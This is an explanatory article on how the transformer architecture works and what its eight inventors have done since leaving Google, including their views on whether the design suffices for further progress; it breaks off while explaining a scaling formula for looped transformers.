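# The inventors of the transformer: where they went and whether they think current AI architectures are enough

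## What is a transformer, and what would it mean for it to be enough?

The transformer is a neural-network design for processing sequences, especially text. Eight Google researchers published it in June 2017: Aidan Gomez, Llion Jones, Łukasz Kaiser, Niki Parmar, Illia Polosukhin, Noam Shazeer, Jakob Uszkoreit and Ashish Vaswani. Most of today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, descend from the transformer. All eight have since left Google. Several now say publicly that the field needs something better, while others work on extending the design inside the companies that train the most capable models. How much they disagree depends on what "enough" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

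### Tokens and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training (512 numbers in the standard 2017 model). The network's layers then revise these vectors repeatedly until each one reflects the text around its token. A last step converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next.

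Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Uszkoreit (2017), in the blog post *Transformer*, explained it with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The word "bank" alone could mean a lender or a shore. The network compares "bank" with every other word in the sentence, gives each a score, and averages the words' vectors using the scores as weights. This average is the new vector for "bank", and a high score for "river" moves it closer to the "shore" meaning.

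Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the exact recipe. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what would be relevant to this token, the key encodes what the token offers for matching, and the value holds the information to pass on. (These glosses are mnemonics. Training sets the matrices, and nobody assigns them meanings.) With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

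Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in a query or a key. In this example, which uses made-up numbers, the three tokens are "the river bank" and d is 4. We will compute the new vector for "bank", whose query is (2, 1, 0, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
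| river | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so for "river" it is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. Softmax turns the scaled scores into weights that sum to one. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each of these by their total, 11.11. The weighted average of the values is then about (3.2, 0.5). If the first entry stood for water and the second for money, "bank" would start evenly split between the two and end up weighted heavily toward water.

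Training depends on the division by √d, which keeps scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, large scores would make softmax give nearly all the weight to one token, and the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the matrices, would shrink to almost nothing.

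Averaging also blurs information from different tokens together. To counter this, Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention operations side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices. After attention, a small ordinary network processes each token separately. The original model used six such layers to read a sentence and six slightly more elaborate ones to write its translation. Because a weighted average is the same whatever order the words are in, the model also adds to each token's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that depends on the token's position.

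### What the design replaced, and at what cost

Before 2017, the leading translation systems relied mostly on recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. Each new state depends on the current word and the previous state, so the network cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. From 2014, researchers added attention to these networks so that a translation program could consult the source words directly. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) kept attention and dropped the recurrent network, hence the title.

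Vaswani and colleagues set the costs side by side. For a text of n tokens with vectors of length d, an attention layer needs a number of operations that grows as n²d, because every token meets every other token. A recurrent layer needs nd², because each of the n steps multiplies a vector by a d-by-d matrix. Attention is therefore cheaper whenever n is smaller than d. For a sentence of 50 tokens and d = 512 the formulas give about 1.3 million against 13 million. At 512 tokens they meet. At 100,000 tokens, a length that mattered to no translator in 2017, attention comes out nearly 200 times dearer. (The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the proportions mean anything.)

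The argument for attention rested on how many operations can run at once, as well as on the total number. A recurrent layer must carry out n steps one after another, while an attention layer needs a constant number however long the text is. The graphics chips used to train neural networks do thousands of multiplications at once, so they gain little on a long series of small jobs and work best on a few large matrix multiplications, which is what attention requires. Uszkoreit said this made training up to ten times faster. Attention also shortens the path between distant words. In a recurrent network, information about "river" has to be preserved through every step between it and "bank", and decisions that span more steps are harder to learn. With attention, any two tokens are one step apart.

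This parallelism applies to training. The whole training text is known in advance, so the model can practise predicting every token at the same time, as long as each prediction uses only the tokens before it. "Attention Is All You Need" ensures this by setting the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. A trained model still generates text one token at a time, and the paper lists making generation "less sequential" among its goals for later work.

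### The results of 2017

The paper's main test was translation, scored by BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's output overlaps with a human translator's. On a standard English–German test, the larger of two transformers scored 28.4. The best earlier result was 26.36, from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. The larger transformer trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. The smaller one trained for twelve hours and scored 27.3. By the paper's estimate, it used about a third as much computation as the least computation-heavy rival with a listed figure.

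The reported English–French scores are inconsistent. The preprint gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in its running text. The conference version, Vaswani and colleagues' *Attention is All you Need*, gives 41.0, while the abstract on the conference's website gives 41.1, along with a lower German score of 27.5. The difference matters because the best earlier ensemble scored 41.29, so a single transformer beat every earlier system if it scored 41.8, but only the single models if it scored 41.0. The smaller transformer scored 38.1, below several older systems. The case for the design in 2017 was therefore strong on German, decent on French, and strongest on the computation needed for training.

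One early result suggested that the transformer might be good for more than translation. With hardly any tuning, a four-layer transformer scored 92.7 on breaking English sentences into their grammatical parts, compared with 93.3 for the best specialised system.

According to a footnote, the eight contributed equally and their names appear in random order. The footnote also lists what each of them did. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention, Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first models, and Shazeer proposed the scaling by √d and the side-by-side attention operations. Parmar and Jones tested variants, and Kaiser and Gomez built much of the software that sped up the research.

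### Scaling, and how the design became the standard

Scaling means improving a model by making it bigger and training it on more text with more computation, while keeping its design roughly the same. The Santa Fe Institute scientists Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer call the belief that scaling is enough "Scale is all you need". *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, uses the phrase to describe the industry's outlook.

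"Attention Is All You Need" already showed a small version of this effect in 2017. With two layers on each side, the model scored 23.7 on the development test. It scored 25.3 with four layers and 25.8 with six. With eight layers the score slipped to 25.5, although the model's raw prediction error kept falling. A larger model, with 213 million adjustable numbers instead of 65 million and three times as many training steps, reached 26.4. The paper reported that, as expected, "bigger models are better". Later researchers fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the same tendency over far larger ranges.

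The transformer probably became the standard because it ran well on the chips that companies could buy, and adding more chips improved the results without anyone having to invent anything. In 2018, OpenAI began its GPT series and Google released its own transformer language model, BERT. Others applied the design to images and sound. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and now co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, has said that the recipe of more data and more computation worked so reliably that every company adopted it. As a side effect, scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) quotes him.

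It is hard to tell what caused this kind of success, because the architecture, the training method and the scale all changed together. The architecture is the layout of the computation, such as the use of attention in place of recurrence. The training method sets the numbers in that layout, for example by having the model predict the next token of existing text, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward strengthens what worked. Scale is the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. A developer can change any one of these without changing the others, so a complaint about "current AI" may be about any of the three.

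### Four meanings of "enough"

Much of the argument concerns AGI, artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary a good deal. Someone who says that current architectures are enough may mean any of these:

1. They are enough for further gains in the next few years.
2. They are enough for AGI by scaling alone.
3. They are enough for AGI once developers add new training methods and tools.
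4. They are the most efficient designs available.

Anyone who believes that scaling alone will lead to AGI must also accept that scaling with additions would. Few other inferences of this kind hold. In particular, further gains from scaling do not imply that it will reach AGI. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation cuts a model's error rate on some task from 20 per cent to 15, then to 12.5, then to 11.25. Each step is a real improvement, but the error never falls below 10 per cent, so more computation alone will never be enough for a job that requires 5. Whether any real ability follows this pattern is an empirical question, but someone can expect steady progress and still think something is missing without contradicting themselves.

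Sutskever holds both views. In a November 2025 interview, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and many took him to mean that progress was ending. The Decoder later added his clarification that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a blog post that collects short remarks by leading researchers, reports that he doubts a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize to measure progress towards AGI, made a similar argument in a 2024 podcast. According to Afifi-Sabet's summary in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he thought language models could still become more powerful and useful but were a dead end as a route to AGI. Models have improved since then, which confirms the first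 part of his position. The improvement would be evidence against the second part only if models could also learn things outside their training data, which is the ability Chollet thinks is missing.

Someone can doubt that scale is enough without blaming the transformer. Yann LeCun, another prominent doubter, bases his argument on training data. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports, in Vietnamese, his estimate that a large language model trains on some 20 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in nearly 100 terabytes through the eyes alone. He concludes that text doesn't provide enough information for understanding the physical world. He may be right, but his comparison doesn't involve attention, and a transformer could train on video. Sutskever objects that models need vastly more examples than people do, whereas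 a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. A new training method might close that gap, or it might take a new architecture. Sutskever declines to say which ideas he has in mind.

Most of the current disagreement is over the claim about additions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, divides his laboratory's effort about equally between scaling and innovation and bets that AGI will need both, according to the post *AGI, ASI, A*I*. That leaves open whether the innovations will be architectural. The same post points out that reasoning models and tool use both arrived after GPT-4, so the progress of recent years is not a clean test of scale. Additions can also disappoint. Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, used to think that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, but he no longer does, according to 机器之心's Chinese report *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构*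 (2026). According to its headline, he is turning to next-generation architectures.

Efficiency is the easiest of the four to give up. A wasteful design can still be enough if someone pays for the chips, and even the best design available may fall short. Vaswani and colleagues never claimed that their design was final. They suspected that something more sophisticated than a dot product might match queries to keys better. For very long texts, they proposed limiting each token to a neighbourhood of r others, which reduces the computation from n²d to rnd but puts distant tokens several steps apart again.

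## When did the eight authors leave, and what reasons did they give?

All eight authors had left Google by the end of 2023. Seven of them founded companies and one joined OpenAI. Those who gave detailed reasons complained that Google was slow to use its researchers' work or had become too bureaucratic. None cited a fault in the transformer as a reason for leaving.

The table lists the authors in roughly the order they left. It includes a date or a warning where the latest information about someone's position is old or uncertain.

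| Author | Left Google | Went to | Latest known position | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Early 2017 | NEAR | NEAR | To start a company |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Cohere | Chief executive of Cohere | To start a company; thought Google slow to adopt the technology |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Adept, Essential AI, Nvidia | Nvidia, since June 2026 | To start a company |
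| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Adept, Essential AI, Anthropic | Anthropic (February 2025) | To start a company |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Inceptive | Inceptive (2024) | To start a company |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | OpenAI | Uncertain; apparently no longer at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Noam Shazeer | October 2021 | Character.AI, then Google again from 2024 | See next row | Google would not release his chatbot |
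| Noam Shazeer | June 2026 | OpenAI | Lead for architecture research at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Sakana AI | Chief technology officer of Sakana AI (March 2026) | Bureaucracy at Google |

For Polosukhin, Vaswani, Parmar and Uszkoreit, the last column records what they left to do. They may have had other reasons too.

### Counting the departures

Polosukhin left Google first, a few months before the paper came out. Gomez, who had joined the project as a 20-year-old undergraduate intern, kept working at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, during his doctorate and left in 2019. Five others left in 2021, and Jones left last, in 2023.

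Seven of the eight left before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a rush to hire people who understood language models. They took a risk on a technology whose commercial value was still in doubt.

Shazeer's departure from Google, reported in June 2026, was his third. He had been away from 2009 to 2012, and he left again in 2021, as did four of the others, before returning in 2024. For nearly two years after that, he was the only one of the eight who worked there. Polosukhin left before the paper was published. The other seven left afterward, Shazeer twice and the rest once each, for a total of eight departures since publication.

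### Shazeer, Meena and Character.AI

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and worked on the search engine's spelling corrector and its advertising technology. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) says he left briefly in 2009 and returned in 2012 to do research at Google Brain. He joined the transformer project late, after overhearing some of the others discuss it in a corridor. The model had only matched the best recurrent networks until he wrote his own version of the code, which outperformed them.

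Kaiser recalls that around the time of publication, Shazeer urged Google's executives to abandon the search index, the catalogue of web pages on which the company's business rests, and train one huge transformer instead. Even Kaiser thought the idea was ridiculous at the time.

Shazeer and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, then built Meena, a chatbot that ran on a version of the transformer. Google described Meena in a research paper in 2020 but refused to let the public use it. According to Huxiu, the company cited safety risks, while Shazeer predicted that conversational programs could replace search and create trillions of dollars in value. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* attributes Shazeer's departure more broadly to Google's slowness in releasing products that used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content.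 In both accounts, Shazeer and Google's management disagreed about whether the technology was good enough to release.

Google had a case. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, later said that going first might not have worked out as well, and that Google could do more once people had seen how such a product worked. Parmar has also defended the company, on the grounds that it had far more at stake than a start-up did. Uszkoreit was less forgiving. He thinks Google could have had a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020, and that the real puzzle is why it did nothing with what its own researchers had shown. (His dates are a guess about a model that Google never trained, so nobody can check them.)

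In October 2021 Shazeer and De Freitas left and founded Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. By early 2024 one estimate put the company's value at $5 billion.

### The return to Google and the move to OpenAI

In August 2024 Google brought Shazeer back by paying to license Character.AI's technology and hiring him, De Freitas and part of their research team, without buying the company. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* and Huxiu put the price at $2.7 billion, while Hindustan Times reports a deal that valued the company at $2.5 billion. The two numbers may measure different things, since a payment for a licence and staff need not equal the value of a company. Either figure is roughly half of the earlier estimate.

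Shazeer owned an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of Character.AI, and press estimates of his proceeds range from $750 million to $1 billion. That range is 30 to 40 per cent of the lower valuation, $2.5 billion.

Google made him a vice president of engineering and one of three technical leaders of Gemini, its main family of models, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. According to The Decoder, Google wanted him above all for its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Decoder judged that these models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic when he left.

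Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI in June 2026, after about 22 months back at Google. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Shazeer would lead the company's research on architecture. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had waited ten years to work with Shazeer.

Shazeer said very little about why he left. He wrote that it was "a difficult decision to move on" and that he looked forward to working with OpenAI's team. Others have offered explanations, each based on different evidence.

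Huxiu presents the move as an inventor of the transformer joining the search for its successor, and argues that the industry now agrees the design has structural weaknesses. The job title gives this reading some support, but architecture research also includes improving the transformer. Shazeer was an early champion of the mixture of experts, a layer with many sub-networks that runs only a few of them for each token, and developers now build such layers into transformers. OpenAI may also want to cut costs as much as it wants more capable models. Huxiu puts the company's expected net loss for 2025 at $38.5 to $39 billion and suggests that a better architecture could make its models cheaper and stronger.

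Access to computing power may be another reason. Hindustan Times reports that former Google employees complained that researchers there had to navigate internal politics to get it. That might have mattered to Shazeer, although as a co-leader of Gemini he could presumably get it more easily than most of his colleagues.

Money is another possible motive. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which could bring their staff larger gains than shares in a company that is already public. It adds that top researchers also weigh each company's chances of leading the field and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly. These points describe people in Shazeer's position in general and are not testimony about why he moved.

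His case shows why companies pay so much for so few people. According to Axios, the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other researchers, none of which a rival can get from their papers. One departure can also prompt others. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

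### Vaswani and Parmar: from Adept to Nvidia and Anthropic

Vaswani and Parmar left Google in 2021 and co-founded Adept, which built AI agents for office work. An agent is a program that carries out tasks, for example by operating other software, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. They soon left Adept, and in December 2022 they founded a second company, Essential AI, with Vaswani as chief executive. Adept raised $350 million the following March, and Amazon hired most of its team in 2024.

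Parmar moved again. Fortune (2025) reported in February of that year that Anthropic had recently hired her. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was giving too much weight to commercial products and too little to safety research. Fortune does not attribute this concern to Parmar. The report is 20 months old and people in this business change employers often, so the table gives a date for her position.

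Vaswani stayed at Essential AI until June 2026, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, hired him and his team. Journalists call such a deal an acqui-hire because the buyer wants the staff more than the business. Axios distinguishes it from the moves that month by Shazeer and Jumper, who left one leading laboratory for a direct rival. Axios describes the Essential AI deal as part of an expected consolidation, in which larger companies absorb small ones.

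That distinction matters when inferring a researcher's opinions from his career. Shazeer already had one of the best jobs in the field and chose another. Vaswani may have had less choice, because a start-up that trains its own models must pay for a lot of computing. He may have joined Nvidia because he liked its research plans, because Essential AI needed money, or both.

The authors founded seven companies, and at three of them a larger firm later hired much of the team. The values in the table are estimates from early 2024. The figure for NEAR is the market value of its digital tokens.

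| Company | Founded | Founders among the eight | Business | Value, early 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR | 2017 | Polosukhin | Blockchain | About $4 billion | Now also promotes "user-owned AI" |
| Cohere | 2019 | Gomez | Language models for businesses | $2.2 billion | About $20 billion after merging with Aleph Alpha in 2026 |
| Adept | 2021 | Vaswani, Parmar | Agents for office work | $1 billion | Amazon hired most of the team in 2024 |
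| Character.AI | 2021 | Shazeer | Chatbot characters | $5 billion | Google licensed its technology and hired part of the team in 2024 |
| Inceptive | 2021 | Uszkoreit | Biotechnology | $300 million | |
| Essential AI | 2022 | Vaswani, Parmar | AI models | | Nvidia hired the team in 2026 |
| Sakana AI | 2023 | Jones | AI research | $200 million | |

Adept, Character.AI and Essential AI all trained their own general models, and the cost of doing so probably helps explain what happened to them. Cost can't be the whole explanation, because Cohere also trains its own models and grew large enough to take over a competitor, the German company Aleph Alpha.

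### Is Kaiser still at OpenAI?

Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its reasoning models, including o1. He was the only one of the eight to move straight to another large AI laboratory by 2023, and as of 2024 he was the only one who had never founded a company.

Sources conflict on whether Kaiser still works at OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced him as one of its research scientists at *Learning Powerful Models from Transformers to Reasoners and Beyond*, a talk for its online community. The podcast Unsupervised Learning described him as a "former researcher at both Google Brain and OpenAI" in the notes to *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an episode released on 3 June 2026. Teamday's online profile, *Lukasz Kaiser*, still lists him at OpenAI.

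The podcast is stronger evidence than the profile, because its host had just spent an hour talking to Kaiser and the wording is hard to misread. If it is right, Kaiser left OpenAI between October 2025 and early June 2026. But this is one line of promotional text that gives no departure date or new employer, so we can say only that he has apparently left.

The episode is partly about whether something else will replace transformers, but nothing in the notes links his departure from OpenAI to the architecture. According to the notes, he is still an enthusiastic daily user of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and credits it with a tenfold gain in his own research productivity.

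Teamday also calls Kaiser the only one of the eight "still engineering at a lab". This is wrong, because Google had already rehired Shazeer to work on Gemini and Anthropic had already hired Parmar. Unlike Kaiser, the other seven all founded companies at some point.

### Gomez, Polosukhin, Uszkoreit and Jones

Gomez left to build Cohere, which sells language models to companies for chatbots, search and similar uses. He has since complained publicly that Google was not modernising or adopting the new technology. His complaint is similar to Shazeer's but broader, because Shazeer wanted to release one finished product, while Gomez was describing the whole company. Google had begun using transformers in its translation service in 2018 and in search in 2019, but the critics wanted a new kind of product built around them.

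Polosukhin may have encountered the same problem in his work at Google. His team was trying to answer questions directly on the search page, where a program has only milliseconds to respond and each answer must cost almost nothing. Over lunch, Uszkoreit suggested attention to him as a way around these limits, and the two of them brought in Vaswani. Polosukhin left in early 2017, before the work was finished, to start the company that became NEAR. His departure has the least to do with the later argument about transformers, because there was not yet a finished transformer to doubt.

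Uszkoreit applied the transformer to biology at Inceptive. He criticized Google's inaction when asked why the company had not produced its own ChatGPT, not when asked why he left.

Jones left for a different reason. He told interviewers in 2023 that Google's bureaucracy had grown until he felt he could get nothing done. With David Ha, another former Google researcher, he co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo, where he was still chief technology officer when he spoke at a conference for investors and bankers in March 2026. One of his subjects there, according to MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), was what kind of organisation produces innovation. (MUIP is the venture-capital arm of the Japanese bank MUFG.)

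His complaint is about freedom to do research, but Parmar, another of the authors, credits Google with investing in the right people and giving them room to explore. Both may be right about their own years there, since she left in 2021 and he stayed two years longer. Researchers can also invent something at a company and later find it frustrating to start the next project there.

Jones has since become the best-known critic of transformers among the eight. According to Voicerank's summary of an interview with him, he has largely stopped working on them because he thinks their success has trapped the industry. This was not the reason he gave for leaving Google.

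### The reasons, sorted

The eight authors have left Google nine times in all since the start of 2017. Seven of those departures were to found a company, and the exceptions were Kaiser's departure and Shazeer's second. People found companies for many reasons, so the rest of what the authors said is more useful.

Shazeer clearly left in 2021 out of frustration that Google wasn't releasing or using its technology, and Gomez's complaints suggest that the same frustration played some part in his departure. Both men were enthusiastic about transformers when they left and thought Google was making too little use of them.

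Research freedom explains one departure, that of Jones.

None of the eight gave access to computing power as a reason for leaving. This makes sense for those who started companies, since researchers who leave Google for a new firm usually have less of it. Computing power could more plausibly explain moves from startups to large companies, such as Shazeer's return to Google in 2024 or Vaswani's arrival at Nvidia, but this is a guess based on the circumstances.

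None of the authors has given doubts about the architecture as a reason for any of the nine departures. Kaiser's departure in 2021 and Shazeer's in 2026 still have no clear explanation. Shazeer's could easily turn out to involve the architecture, given the job he took. Kaiser's is less likely to, because he moved from one company that trained transformers to another.

The founders' choice of technology also suggests that they did not leave because they thought the transformer was a dead end. In early 2024, every company on the list except NEAR was using transformer technology, including Sakana AI.

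### Leaving Google and leaving the frontier

Some of the eight authors stayed in mainstream AI after leaving Google, although news stories about the "transformer eight" tend to treat leaving as giving up on it. According to the latest reports, two of the eight work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Shazeer is at OpenAI and Parmar is at Anthropic. Kaiser also worked at a frontier lab until at least October 2025.

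Shazeer has worked on large language models almost continuously. He trained them at Character.AI, helped lead Gemini at Google, and now leads architecture research at OpenAI. Parmar spent about three years at start-ups before joining Anthropic.

Gomez and Vaswani are harder to classify. Cohere trains large language models but sells them to businesses and does not usually compete to build the most capable one. Nvidia supplies the chips on which most frontier models run and also trains its own models. Vaswani therefore remains close to the frontier, though he does not work for one of the leading laboratories.

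The other three have moved further away. Jones works on alternatives to the mainstream at a much smaller laboratory. Uszkoreit applies the design to biology, where a model succeeds if it helps produce useful medicines, which it can do without approaching general intelligence. Polosukhin runs a blockchain project and argues that users, rather than a few large companies, should control AI systems. He objects to who owns the technology, and would do so whatever architecture the companies used.

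## What faults in their own design have the authors named?

The authors' best-known complaint is that a transformer does the same amount of computation on every token, however easy or hard it is. Several of them raised it in March 2024 at GTC, Nvidia's yearly conference. Two of them had helped propose a remedy six years earlier, but few developers adopted it. Models have since partly worked around the problem by writing out their reasoning before they answer.

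### The panel of March 2024

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hosted the discussion. The programme (NVIDIA, 2024) listed all eight authors, but Parmar could not attend. The other seven had never shared a stage before. The discussion took place six months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the authors' remarks concern models such as GPT-4, which normally began answering immediately.

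Gomez said, "I think the world needs something better than the transformer". He hoped a successor would reach a new level of performance and, according to NVIDIA, thought everyone on stage hoped so too. It bothered him that current models were so similar to those of six or seven years before. He later told VentureBeat that he had felt this way since the day after the team submitted the paper.

He told VentureBeat that transformers use memory inefficiently and that long inputs require too much computation. He also thought the models had more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than they needed, and that reusing the same ones in several parts of the network might make the models ten times smaller. He admitted that his co-authors disagreed about when a successor would come, and perhaps about whether one would.

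The fullest record of the panel is a Chinese transcript on BlockTempo, a cryptocurrency news site. It is a rough translation and sometimes names the wrong speaker. For example, it has Gomez describing a laboratory full of robots and biologists, which must be Uszkoreit's. The table matches the main remarks to the four meanings of "enough", but it may repeat some of the transcript's errors.

| Speaker | Remark | Which "enough" it concerns |
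|---|---|---|
| Gomez | The world needs something better | Most efficient design; possibly further gains |
| Jones | The transformer is probably no longer the most powerful design, but a successor must be "clearly, obviously better" to displace it | Most efficient design |
| Polosukhin | A large model uses a trillion parameters on "2+2", so adaptive computation has to come | Most efficient design |
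| Uszkoreit | Models should spend effort according to difficulty; reasoning is the next step | Most efficient design; AGI with additions |
| Kaiser | The team missed its original goal, a model that revises text as people do | AGI with additions |
| Vaswani | Models need feedback from the world | AGI with additions |
| Shazeer | Today's models are too cheap and too small | Further gains |

The last column is an interpretation, because the published accounts do not record anyone mentioning AGI. Kaiser contrasted language models, which write from start to finish, with image generators that improve a whole picture in repeated passes. His remark is the hardest to classify, because making language models work that way could require a new architecture or only a new way of training.

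Shazeer was the least dissatisfied. He compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion, and Polosukhin replied that they were now waiting for fusion. Someone on stage, unnamed in an attendee's notes on the website of IN2P3, a French physics institute, also expected the field to end up with a hybrid. The remark follows a complaint about state-space models, a newer kind of recurrent design, so the speaker probably meant a mixture of recurrence and attention.

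### The same work for every token

Adaptive computation means letting a model do more processing on hard inputs than on easy ones. Uszkoreit supported it because, he said, nobody wants to use too much computation on an easy problem or too little on a hard one. Too much wastes money, but too little may leave the problem unsolved, which is more serious for anyone who hopes to reach AGI with the transformer.

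A dense model wastes computation by using all its parameters on every token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the usual rule is two operations per parameter per token. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) also uses this estimate. By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations on each token.

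If someone asks such a model for "2+2", the answer "4" is one token and costs 140 billion operations, plus as much again for each token of the question. A calculator needs one addition. In a mathematical proof, the token that settles the crucial step also gets 140 billion operations, and so does the word "the" beside it. The whole proof costs more because it is longer: 1,000 tokens take 140 trillion operations. But a very hard question with a one-word answer gets only one word's worth of work after the model has read it. (The rule leaves out the cost of comparing tokens in attention. That cost depends on the length of the text, so it does not adapt to difficulty either.)

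A mixture of experts makes the fixed amount smaller but not adaptive, because it usually runs the same number of sub-networks for every token.

Shazeer did a similar calculation on stage and was untroubled by the result. A model with half a trillion parameters does about a trillion operations per token. BlockTempo quotes his price per operation as "10 to 18 dollars", but he must have said 10⁻¹⁸ dollars, because that gives his total of one dollar per million tokens. Answering "2+2" in one token therefore wastes a ten-thousandth of a cent. He estimated that reading a model's output was a hundred times cheaper than reading a paperback.

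He also pointed out that models were already clever enough to use a calculator. Kaiser agreed that some work should be done outside the network, and saw the choice largely as a matter of efficiency. Neither answer helps with hard problems for which no such tool exists.

### The Universal Transformer

Uszkoreit and Kaiser had worked on adaptive computation long before the panel. In July 2018, thirteen months after the transformer appeared, they were among the authors of a modified version. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, replaced the stack of different layers with one layer that the model applies repeatedly to its own output:

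Hᵗ = F(Hᵗ⁻¹ + Pᵗ)

Here Hᵗ holds the vectors of all the tokens after step t. F is attention followed by a small network, with the same parameters at every step. Pᵗ extends the original model's position pattern to mark the step number as well. The model still processes all tokens in parallel, but F can run any number of times, so the number of steps no longer has to be fixed in advance.

A halting rule, which the team took from earlier work by Alex Graves, determines when the model stops. At each step the model computes a probability of stopping for every token and adds it to that token's running total. When the total nears one, the token is finished, and the model copies its vector forward unchanged while it works on the others. The process ends when every token is finished or the model reaches a maximum number of steps. Gouws and Dehghani (2018) illustrated this in *Moving Beyond Translation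 with the Universal Transformer* with Uszkoreit's earlier sentence about crossing the river to reach the bank. The model could spend more steps on the ambiguous word "bank" than on "I" or "river".

Dehghani and colleagues tested the Universal Transformer on bAbI, a set of twenty tasks that ask questions about short stories. Some questions depend on one fact from the story, and others on two or three combined. When trained on all twenty tasks together, with the larger of two training sets, an ordinary transformer got 22.1 per cent of answers wrong and failed twelve tasks. The Universal Transformer got 0.47 per cent wrong and failed none. The halting rule reduced its error rate to 0.29 per cent.

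The model also took more steps on harder questions, averaging 2.3 per token on questions that needed one fact, 3.1 on those that needed two and 3.8 on those that needed three. But in the three-fact stories, many tokens stopped after a step or two, and only a few took many more.

Halting made a larger difference on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word from several sentences of context. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the right word, so lower is better. On the development set, the ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 5,122, compared with 279 for a Universal Transformer with six fixed steps and 134 for one with halting.

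In English–German translation, the Universal Transformer scored 0.9 BLEU higher than a transformer with the same number of parameters, but the halting rule, which adapts the number of repeats, made translation slightly worse. Repeating the layer helped on all these tests, while the halting rule had mixed results.

### Why the idea did not spread

Later measurements suggest that the Universal Transformer's main obstacle was computation. Reusing a layer saves parameters, but each use takes as much computation as running a new layer of the same size. A one-layer model also needs a much larger layer to have as many parameters as a six-layer model, and it must run that layer several times. The translation comparison matched the models by number of parameters, so it probably favoured the Universal Transformer.

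Schwethelm and colleagues compared repeated and ordinary layers at equal computation. They trained 116 models, each of which did about 20 layers' worth of work per token. The ordinary models had 20 different layers. The others, known as looped transformers, ran a shared block of middle layers two, four or eight times. The team then fitted one formula to all the results:

L = E + A(N₁ + rᵠN₂)⁻ᵅ + BD⁻ᵝ

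L is the model's prediction error and E is the part of that error that scaling can't remove. N₁ counts the parameters that the model uses once, N₂ counts those in the repeated block, r is the number of repeats and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the block helps. If φ were 1, running one block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, repeating the block would not help at all.

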